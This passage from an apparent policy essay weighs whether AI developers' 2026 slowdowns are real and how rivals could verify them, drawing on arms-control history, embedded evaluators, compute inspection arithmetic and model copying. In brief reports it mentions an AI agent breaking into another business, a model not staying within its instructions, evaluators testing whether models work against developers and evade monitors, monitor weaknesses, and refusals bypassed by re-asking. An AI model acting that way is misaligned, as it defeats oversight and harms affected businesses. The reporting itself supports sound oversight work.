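Other drawbacks continue after a pause ends. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the model use it monitors. The staff Anthropic transferred are no longer making its models more capable, so its next model could arrive more than six weeks late. If AI is speeding up research, each week of delay also loses more progress than it used to. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, so six weeks of progress in late 2026 would equal between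 8 and 18 weeks at the old rate.

Customers may also leave if a rival releases something better, and they may not come back when the delayed model appears. Researchers who want to build the most capable systems may leave too, which is close to what Kennedy feared about his weapons scientists. But a company can also lose people by going too fast. Siddiqui linked OpenAI's caution to resignations and public warnings from researchers. No company has published figures showing which effect is larger.

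### Who answered

The clearest response came from OpenAI and concerned inspection. Bloomberg reported on 11 September that Altman had told staff he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival companies. The next day, Amodei published his essay on pacing and committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators without waiting for other companies. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Altman agreed that frontier development needed pacing and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. This exchange fits Osgood's plan better than any of the pauses because Anthropic took a specific, reversible step that required little sacrifice, and invited others to reciprocate.

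Altman also accepted that pacing means going more slowly than a company could. He said the delay was worth it and that companies didn't need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption to start, according to The Free Press Journal. OpenAI's later decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is consistent with this, but the company cited its own safety standards and did not present the decision as a response to Anthropic.

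Google is the hardest case for the hope that restraint will spread by example. Hassabis supported Amodei's proposal in September. That same month, Logan Kilpatrick, a manager at Google, said the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". Google released four frontier models in the Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. It was taking customers while OpenAI withheld a finished model. None of this contradicts Hassabis outright, since pacing allows releases and outsiders can't tell how fast Google would otherwise have gone.

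Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April, the day after Anthropic said it had no plans to release Mythos publicly. But R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* (2026) reported that Muse Spark ranked fourth on Artificial Analysis's index, behind models already on sale. Meta could hardly have matched Anthropic's restraint, because it had shown no comparable model to withhold. Elon Musk backed the September proposal for xAI, but his endorsement did not bind the company to any particular delay.

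Anthropic also kept releasing models. It released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after OpenAI's September pause began. Anthropic may not have known about the pause, and a company can't respond to a rival's step until that step is public.

By the end of November, the companies had matched each other's statements and one promise about inspection. None had publicly said that it was delaying a training run because a rival had delayed one, but Anthropic's latest announcement was only a day old, so it was too soon to expect that.

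### Would the delay have happened anyway?

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining, and nobody outside will see pretraining start. The company's own documents are the only evidence for either. In its prospectus of 26 October, Anthropic told investors that it had chosen to delay pretraining by more than a month to protect its weights. This is stronger evidence than an essay, because a false statement in a prospectus would carry legal risk. Even Tech Trenches accepts that the company probably moved something.

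The same commentary argues that the delay was commercially convenient. Anthropic described it as a risk before its shares were listed on 19 November, and as leadership on safety 11 days later. WPXI reported that the shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day the essay was published, well above their gains earlier in the session. Index funds had to buy the stock that day because MSCI was adding it to its global indexes, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay.

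R&D World thought a shortage of computing power had probably also contributed to Anthropic's decision to limit access to Mythos, since the company had just restricted how subscribers could use its existing models. One could also object that OpenAI had little choice about its August and September pauses, since any company whose AI agent had broken into another business would have to repair its own systems, if only to avoid being sued.

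The companies reply that their caution has been expensive and has slowed them down. OpenAI says the new security requirements were very costly and delayed its frontier research. In October the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin accused Anthropic of wanting only to win the race to superintelligence, citing its $500 billion of computing deals and its revised safety promises, among other things. Amodei answered with nine decisions that he said had cost the company money or delayed it. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), they included holding back Mythos and turning away companies under Chinese control. Amodei says that no incident prompted the training delay and that he will extend it if the work is not good enough by January.

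Real restraint means that a company could have gone ahead, would have gained by doing so, and didn't. Nobody can observe what it would otherwise have done, but some facts would help to tell restraint from an ordinary delay:

- The company had a finished model, or had the computers and staff ready to start training.
- It said beforehand what it was holding back and what would end the delay.
- It put the time and people into safety work, with results that others can examine.
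- It kept holding back after a rival released something better.

Mythos does best on the first of these, because partners were already using the model while the public waited. A lack of computers could still explain part of the wait, and only Anthropic's records of its spare capacity would show how much. OpenAI's September pause produced repairs that outsiders can partly confirm, such as a fix for a flaw its agents found in Brotli, a widely used compression tool. The pause was worthwhile, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI was willing to fall behind, since the company restarted as soon as it thought the repairs were done. Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra put OpenAI at a greater disadvantage, because Google was releasing models at the time. But reports said the model did not reliably stay within its instructions, and a company might withhold such a model simply because customers would complain.

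Anthropic has delayed training but has not yet faced the hardest of these tests. If Google or OpenAI has moved ahead by January and the security work is unfinished, waiting longer would put Anthropic further behind, so it would be good evidence that the company meant what it said. Starting on time would be harder to interpret. Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough, so outsiders could not tell whether it had met its standard or lowered it.

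## Checking that a rival is holding back

Anthropic's competitors have only the company's own documents as evidence that it postponed its training run. An inspector with access to its computers could check, but would also learn how Anthropic builds its models. States face the same problem when they try to verify limits on weapons. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call it the main obstacle to arms control and the reason rivals keep paying for arms that both would be better off without.

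### Enough inspection, but not too much

A state that gives up a weapon wants to see enough of its rival's forces to know that the rival has given it up too. But the rival will refuse any inspection that would make it more vulnerable to attack. The Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control* points out that the information used to monitor an agreement can also reveal other capabilities or targets.

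Suppose an inspector needs at least 10 visits a year to catch cheating. If the host can tolerate 15, the two sides can settle on any number from 10 to 15. If the host can tolerate only 6, no number works, and both keep arming even though both would prefer a deal.

Iraq had this problem after the Gulf War of 1991. The United Nations sent inspectors to make sure it gave up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes, and Iraq repeatedly obstructed them. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stocks in 1991, so it had been hiding much less than its behaviour suggested. But it did have a reason to keep inspectors away from sensitive places. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspection mission to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services.

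An inspector at an AI company could learn its training methods or, worse, help someone steal a model's weights. A hostile state could also use an accurate list of its rival's data centres to choose targets for attack.

### Telling forbidden work from permitted work

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception*, trace the difference to two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. When the two look alike, inspectors have to look very closely to find a violation. Integration is how widely the technology is used across military organisations and the civilian economy. The more a site does besides the forbidden work, the more unrelated secrets an inspector will see there, and the less inspection the host will accept. Control is hardest when a technology is highly integrated and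 its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart.

Missile silos have no civilian use and stand apart from other industry, so in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union could limit their long-range missile launchers without inspectors, by counting them from space. Biotechnology is harder to check because its equipment has civilian uses and sits among other industrial processes. War on the Rocks gives the example of a fermenter, which may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, in a building full of valuable processes unrelated to weapons. This is partly why the treaty against biological weapons still has no standing inspection system. Political disputes over export controls and commercial confidentiality also contributed, though confidentiality is a concern partly because inspectors could see those unrelated processes.

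Outsiders can find a large data centre, much as they can find a missile site, but they cannot see whether its chips are designing a drug or looking for flaws in a power company's software. In that respect AI is closer to biotechnology. Civilian and military uses are also highly integrated, because hospitals, banks and armed forces may all use the same model on the same machines.

Some limits can be easier to check than others. A ban on military AI would require inspectors to judge the purpose of each task, while a ban on training runs above 10^26 FLOP would apply whatever the run was for. Inspectors would still have to distinguish training from answering customers' questions, but the two produce different patterns of traffic between chips.

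### What inspectors could measure

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, sets out how states might check one another's AI development without exposing models, data or code. It draws on existing research and 18 interviews with experts, and covers only projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months.

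Inspectors would have to confirm that a developer described its declared computing accurately and that the resulting model passes the agreed tests. They would also have to rule out undeclared computing in both known and hidden data centres. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of checking, so that if a cheat defeated one, another could still catch it.

| Layer | What it could reveal | How ready it is |
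|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | What each chip has been running | Some are already common, but a state may not trust chips from a rival's supplier |
| Taps on the network between chips | Traffic that does not fit the declared work | Could be added to existing chips, but needs better analysis and, for the strongest versions, new hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | More computing than the declared work explains | Could be added to existing data centres, but the methods are unproven |
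| Whistleblower programmes | Anything that staff know and will report | Ready, but depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Staff interviews | Inconsistent accounts | Ready, but some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites, purchases and plans | In use, but its findings are hard for others to check |

Power metering is an example of how several of these checks would work together. The developer hands over a sealed record of a training run, with its code, data and copies of the model saved at intervals. On a computer both sides trust, the inspectors repeat randomly chosen stretches of the run and see whether they get the same result. They then add up the computing used in all the declared work and compare the total with the amount implied by the data centre's electricity use.

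Thirty thousand H100 chips can perform about 10^26 FLOP in three months. If the declared work accounts for only 20,000 of them but the power readings are consistent with all 30,000 running, about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP is missing, which is above the European threshold. Inspectors would easily notice a gap that large. But if their estimate is accurate only to within 5 per cent, the developer could hide 5 × 10^24 FLOP every three months, or 2 × 10^25 in a year. A developer might also pad its records with work it never needed, or design data and code to pass the repeat test. Baker and colleagues list detecting such fakes as an unsolved problem.

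Finding hidden data centres starts with counting chips. A few companies make nearly all of the most advanced chips, so their sales records show where most of them first went, but buyers can resell or smuggle them afterwards. Satellite images and public records can help to find large sites, but they don't show what runs inside.

Outsiders already test finished models. METR published evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. But a test applies only to the model the developer hands over, so a rival also needs some way to know that the developer isn't running a stronger one elsewhere.

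Baker and colleagues found plausible solutions to every problem they identified, but many have yet to be built. They expect that a determined state could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until engineers have built them and tested them against attack. For now, an agreement would have to rely mainly on people. They also warn that inspection can do harm by leaking secrets or concentrating power. A chip that reports on its owner might also let someone else switch it off, so they suggest that any enforcement through chips should need the approval of several parties.

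### Evaluators inside the companies

Companies have started with a simpler method, letting in outside evaluators. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit embedded evaluators, whom Amodei called the key to making any pacing commitment verifiable. The evaluators would check that a company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished models.

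CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Reuters found Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets. A person familiar with such reviews told Reuters that information a company considers crucial intellectual property may also be what an evaluator needs to judge the danger. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and let evaluators disclose any limits on their access.

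Anthropic announced its arrangement the next day. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three levels of access. At the lowest, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, reviews a narrow topic and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without approval. Only METR has reached the top level, which adds access like an employee's.

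OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements for a first phase involving METR and three other AI safety research organisations: Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms differ between agreements, and Apollo's are the most detailed. The table compares them with METR's terms at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
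| Access | Company computers, office space and internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds as infeasible to share, a security risk or intellectual property |
| Staff | May talk to METR as they would to a colleague, except about the topics above | OpenAI chooses whom Apollo can talk to, and Apollo needs its confirmation or independent evidence to publish what they say |
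| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain their effect |

thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed OpenAI's choice of assessors but judged that the terms fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the scheme as fulfilling the White House Accord, without mentioning his pledge. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that Transluce can see only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI also acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October.

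The two companies' schemes have different purposes. OpenAI says its first assessments concentrate on alignment and safeguards. Apollo, for example, will examine whether training has rewarded models for working against their developers, and whether monitors would notice models doing this. Such assessments could reveal a serious danger, but they won't show a competitor whether OpenAI has slowed down. Anthropic's scheme could show competitors whether Anthropic has slowed down, because its evaluators' job includes checking whether the company keeps its commitments.

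The 14-day wait would make a good test. Tech Trenches observes that Amodei's essay allows for an evaluator to judge what counts as safety work, but does not mention anyone checking the 14 days, logging which jobs used the new model or publishing the log. METR's team could check the wait if Anthropic kept a log that its own researchers could not alter. A competitor would need to know only that the log was complete and contained no forbidden jobs, so Anthropic could keep the details of the research secret.

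Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But those examiners work for a public authority that can give banks orders, whereas Anthropic chose METR, which can only publish its findings. Amodei's proposed legislation would make embedded evaluators compulsory, which would at least stop a company from sending them away after a bad report.

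METR has shown that it will disagree with a company that gives it access. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR's staff have also spent three weeks attacking each of the two companies' systems for monitoring AI agents, and found new weaknesses in both. An inspector who relies on a company's logs needs to know about such weaknesses.

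Having METR inside both Anthropic and OpenAI could help, because one team's judgements are easier to compare than two teams' judgements. But it also means that spies could steal secrets from both companies by breaching one organisation. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its public systems. METR believed they had obtained nothing sensitive.

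### METR's review of Anthropic's speed

METR produced the most detailed outside study of an AI company's pace, working inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and reporting on 5 November. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, stressed that this work was separate from the embedded evaluator scheme and had begun well before it.

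METR wanted to know whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, how much of any change was due to AI, and what might stop it from speeding up further. thezvi quotes METR's summary of the evidence in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic provided test scores for unreleased models, measures of how efficiently it trained them, figures on computing and staff, and records of how much code its teams wrote. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff on topics agreed in advance, which excluded the most sensitive ones.

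The main measurement compares growth in an index of AI test scores before and after October 2025. Anthropic compiles the index, its own version of Epoch AI's, from many tests. METR estimated that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. METR's overall estimate, which it considered very uncertain, was that the pace of progress had doubled. Interviews and surveys were consistent with that estimate and indicated that AI had helped mainly by assisting human researchers.

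The surveys are weaker evidence. Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This does not contradict a doubling for the whole company, because a programmer who works 12 times as fast may still have to wait for experiments to finish. But an inspector who relied on what staff say about their own speed could greatly overestimate how much AI has sped up the company.

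Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October. thezvi notes that someone who looked only at the public models could have argued that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The internal scores made that argument hard to maintain. Deep access also changed the minds of METR's own team, who follow the field professionally and had not expected much acceleration.

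The review also provided some evidence on whether Anthropic had passed one of its own limits. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that, from her reading of the report and the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic seemed to have passed the policy's threshold for a dramatic acceleration of research. That threshold refers to the pace of progress in 2018–2024, whereas METR's comparison begins in March 2024, so the doubling alone does not establish whether Anthropic passed it. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

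Unlike the embedded evaluator scheme, this review let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including its analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said that revealing what caused the speed-up would be commercially damaging and might show other developers how to go faster.

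This is a commercial form of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off. McCandlish has a point, since evidence that Anthropic was racing could help its rivals to race. But if that evidence is withheld, the rivals have to trust METR's judgement and the data Anthropic chose to provide. thezvi thinks Congress should demand the full report. A regulator or an evaluator whom all the developers trusted could read such evidence and publish only its conclusion.

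### What stays out of sight

Some kinds of progress are hard for even a good inspector to see. New algorithms are the hardest, since a researcher can have an important idea without using any chips. Testing the idea may take a few hundred chips for a week, far below the scale that Baker and colleagues consider. An evaluator inside the company might hear about it, but a foreign government probably would not.

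Better algorithms also make it harder for inspectors to detect projects later. If the number of chips needed halves every year, as assumed earlier, a run that takes 30,000 chips today would take about 940 in five years. An inspection system designed to find projects with thousands of chips would then miss it.

Internal use of an unreleased model leaves few outward signs. Companies participating in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* addressed this by giving METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning, along with information about how they used AI internally. METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically instead of waiting for product launches. However, the companies had to approve any non-public information that METR published.

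Large numbers of AI agents can also produce more records than people can read. After the Hugging Face break-in, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

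A secret project with few chips would be hard to find but also slow. A project with 2,000 H100s would take 45 months to perform the 10^26 FLOP that 30,000 H100s can perform in three months at the same efficiency. It could go much faster if it started from a copy of somebody else's model.

### How quickly a check has to work

Suppose inspections are independent and each has a probability p of catching a violation. The chance that n inspections all miss it is (1 − p)^n. If p is 0.2, this chance is 0.8 after one inspection, 0.64 after two and 0.41 after four. It takes 11 inspections to have at least a 90 per cent chance of catching the violation.

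Those 11 inspections take almost three years if inspectors come every three months, and less than a year if they come every month. The table shows the chance of catching a violation before the violator benefits from it.

| Inspections | Pays off in 3 months | Pays off in 6 months | Pays off in 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every three months | 20% | 36% | 59% |
| Every month | 49% | 74% | 93% |
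| Every week | 95% | 99.7% | Over 99.9% |

American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so three months of secret work could be enough to take the lead from a rival that had kept its word. Inspections every three months would probably come too late. Monthly inspections might be enough to check a developer that is 12 months behind. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms that only slightly prefer pacing can sustain it only if hidden progress is discovered quickly.

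The other side also needs time to respond to a violation. If a violation would give the violator an advantage after six months, but the parties spend two months arguing over what the inspectors found, only the first four monthly inspections can catch it in time. The chance of catching it in time then falls from 74 to 59 per cent.

The formula overstates the chance of detection when inspections repeat the same mistake. For example, the forbidden work might be equally likely to be at a site the inspectors visit or somewhere they never go. If each visit to the right site has a 40 per cent chance of finding the work, the first visit still has a 20 per cent chance of success overall. But after six visits the chance is 48 per cent, rather than the 74 per cent the formula gives, and no number of visits can raise it above 50 per cent. Adding a different kind of check, such as a whistleblower programme,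 can therefore help more than doubling the number of visits.

The same arithmetic applies to whistleblowers. If each of 200 people in a secret project independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, there is an 87 per cent chance that somebody will. With 20 people, it is 18 per cent. In a country that imprisons informants, the chance for each person would be much lower.

Frequent checks also produce more false alarms. If 2 per cent of inspections wrongly suggest a violation, monthly inspections of five developers have a 70 per cent chance of producing at least one false alarm a year. A rival that resumed racing after every alarm would soon destroy the agreement. The parties would therefore need to agree on a way to investigate suspicious results quickly enough to leave time for a response.

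How often inspectors need to come depends on the breach. The small secret project would take 45 months, so intelligence agencies with only a 5 per cent chance of finding it each month would have a 90 per cent chance of finding it before it finished. A company that broke a 14-day waiting period could have what it wanted before the period ended. A monthly visit has about an even chance of falling within those 14 days, and if inspectors then have a 20 per cent chance of noticing the breach, they catch it about 9 per cent of the time. Only somebody already inside the company, or a log that nobody there can edit, would be likely to reveal it.

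## Capabilities that can be copied

Copying helps secret projects, and it also weakens restraint that a company practises openly. Refusing to build or sell something dangerous achieves little if everyone can soon get it elsewhere. How soon they can get it depends on what is available to copy.

### What inspectors can count and owners can give back

| | Cost of the first | Cost of the second | Can inspectors count it? | Can anyone recall it? |
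|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | Billions of dollars for plants and reactors | Another full load of material | Yes, by weight | Yes |
| Pathogens | A sample, plus years of skilled work to make a weapon | Almost nothing, since they grow | No, a vial can become a stockpile | Only from known stocks |
| Model weights | Tens of millions of dollars or more | The price of a disk | Only while the developer holds every copy | No |
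| Algorithmic ideas | Months or years of experiments | A conversation, then some engineering | No | No |

Fissile material is the enriched uranium or plutonium that explodes in a nuclear weapon. The Manhattan Project spent most of its roughly $2 billion making it. Inspectors assume, as a rule of thumb, that each uranium bomb needs about 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Owners can also hand the material over, as Kazakhstan did in 1994, when the United States flew out about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

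It is hard to be sure that every sample of a pathogen has been accounted for. In 2014 workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom at the US National Institutes of Health, decades after governments had agreed to keep the virus in only two laboratories.

Meta used about 31 million H100 GPU-hours to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, which at $2 an hour comes to $62 million, not counting salaries and experiments. The weights take up about 810 gigabytes, and an ordinary office connection of one gigabit a second could copy them in under two hours.

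Ideas are even easier to pass on. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that AI companies spend most of their computing budget on experiments, and a rival that learns which experiments worked can skip many of them.

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) point out in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* that counting some digital weapons can even destroy them. An attack that depends on an unknown software flaw stops working once the other side learns about the flaw and repairs it, whereas an artillery shell works just as well after an inspector has counted it.

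### Chips as the scarce material

In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb from public information. Within about three years they had a design that experts thought would work. Controls on nuclear weapons have lasted anyway, because a state with a design still needs fissile material. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons accept inspections that track this material.

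Advanced chips come closest to filling that role in AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues divide the inputs to AI into algorithms, data and compute, and observe that the first two are easy to copy or steal, while the supply chain for chips passes through a few chokepoints. Compute also seems to matter most for staying at the frontier. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and copying probably can't make up for a gap that large.

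But controlling chips is less effective than controlling uranium. Physics fixes the amount of uranium a bomb needs, while the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. A chip can also train one model after another.

Running a copied model takes far fewer chips than training one. The British government's AI Security Institute, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, priced a long attempt at a simulated network attack at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the frontier within a year.

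A shortage of chips hardly restrains a criminal who wants one AI hacker, though it does restrain a developer who wants to run thousands of AI researchers. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary working paper, counts low barriers to entry among the reasons AI is harder to control than nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The barriers are low for using a published model, but not yet for training a frontier one.

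### Biological weapons after 1969

Biological weapons are the closest precedent, since they too spread by copying. The United States built an arsenal during and after the Second World War. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same, and by 1973 the country had destroyed its stocks.

The United States gave up little by renouncing biological weapons. Nixon's advisers doubted that they were much use in war, and the country could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The biologist Matthew Meselson argued that it was also not in the United States' interest to pioneer a cheap weapon of mass destruction that much poorer countries could then copy. His argument applies more directly to AI, since a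 leader in any race has some reason to hold back when its research would mostly spare its followers the work of doing their own.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans developing, making and keeping biological weapons, but it does not provide for inspections. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

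The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its programme. Biopreparat, which outwardly made medicines, worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. If 30,000 people worked on it for 15 years before one of them told the West, each person's chance of doing so was about two in a million a year, compared with the 1 per cent assumed in the previous section's whistleblower example.

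Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. If Soviet leaders believed the same, inspections might have helped by showing them that the American programme had really ended.

The United States has kept to its renunciation of biological weapons, and no state has openly used them in war since. Most countries joined the treaty and seem never to have built an arsenal. But the Soviet Union, which had the largest program to hide, built biological weapons despite the ban. Iraq had also signed the treaty, but it still filled bombs and missile warheads with anthrax and botulinum toxin before the Gulf War of 1991.

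Lack of skill has held back smaller groups. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax in Tokyo in 1993 and apparently hurt nobody, partly because it had grown a harmless vaccine strain. AI could weaken this protection by supplying the expertise the cult lacked.

### Five ways out of the laboratory

An AI capability can spread through published weights, theft, distillation, independent rediscovery and departing staff. Publishing the weights spreads it most completely, because anyone can then download the model, remove its safeguards and run it where the developer can't see. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused to help with hacking tasks, but that asking again got past the refusals.

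People have leaked model weights and stolen trade secrets. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to its first LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing the company's AI trade secrets while building a business in China.

Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, doesn't require a break-in. Developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

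Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) describes a later Anthropic report that names seven Chinese developers. The report attributes 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, over nine times the February total for three companies. Anthropic also says Alibaba used Claude to develop its own training systems. Zhipu reportedly tried to extract cyber skills from Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model, but switched to an older model because Fable's defences were too hard to beat.

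Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reported that OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot on 30 September. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) covers an official advisory from the same month and cautions that the published figures do not measure how widespread the practice is in China.

The accusers have something to gain, because Anthropic cites distillation as a reason to keep restrictions on chip sales. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* in the Chinese state-run Global Times, quote Tian Feng, who calls distillation a standard technique and sees the accusations as an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Tian isn't neutral either, since he used to run a research institute at SenseTime, one of the seven developers on Anthropic's later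 list. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* gives better evidence that the practice is common, from a Reuters review of over 300 Chinese papers, patents and other records, though those records don't establish who used fraudulent accounts.

It is uncertain how much distillation helps. Epoch AI guesses that it can cut the compute needed to reach broadly similar ability several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Small students are also much less capable than the original model. On GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5 per cent, a student with 32 billion weights scored 62.1 and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8.

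Developers can make distillation harder. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports Anthropic's early estimate that new safeguards cut the data harvested by 90 to 99 per cent. It also cites unverified reports that the Chinese developers then turned to OpenAI's Astra. If those reports are right, Anthropic's safeguards mostly shifted the copying to another company.

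Rivals can also reproduce an advance on their own, and they try harder once they know it is possible. Epoch AI cites a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. A company that announces a dangerous ability therefore encourages rivals to reproduce it, even if the company withholds the model.

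Departing staff take knowledge with them too, including which experiments failed. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and California doesn't enforce most agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments paid its weapons scientists to do civilian research so that they wouldn't sell their skills elsewhere. AI companies already pay researchers very well, but some still leave.

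A company that withholds a finished model stops others from copying its abilities through publication or distillation. Those abilities can still spread through theft, rediscovery and departing staff. These routes are probably slower, unless a thief gets the model's weights.

### How far behind the copies are

Open-weight models lagged behind closed ones by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, according to Epoch AI. For each day, Epoch took the best open model on its index of test scores and found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The average lag would be six months if the open model had to score strictly higher than the closed one. The gap in scores was 8 index points, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 11.

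In July AISI estimated that open models trail closed ones in cyber ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The seven-month figure comes from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, in which GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released in November. AISI considers the network attack weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

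The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the same model separately and also found its cyber skills comparable to those of Opus 4.6. Overall, though, CAISI found it similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. By October, Epoch AI put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

These figures may well be too low. Epoch AI points out that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public tests. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Leading companies also withhold some models. Anthropic held Mythos back for four months, so a follower that matched it six months after its general release would be ten months behind.

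The lag also changes with each large advance. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that open developers took over a year to match GPT-4, but only four months to release a capable reasoning model after OpenAI released its first. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which a frontier company jumps ahead and the others then work out how.

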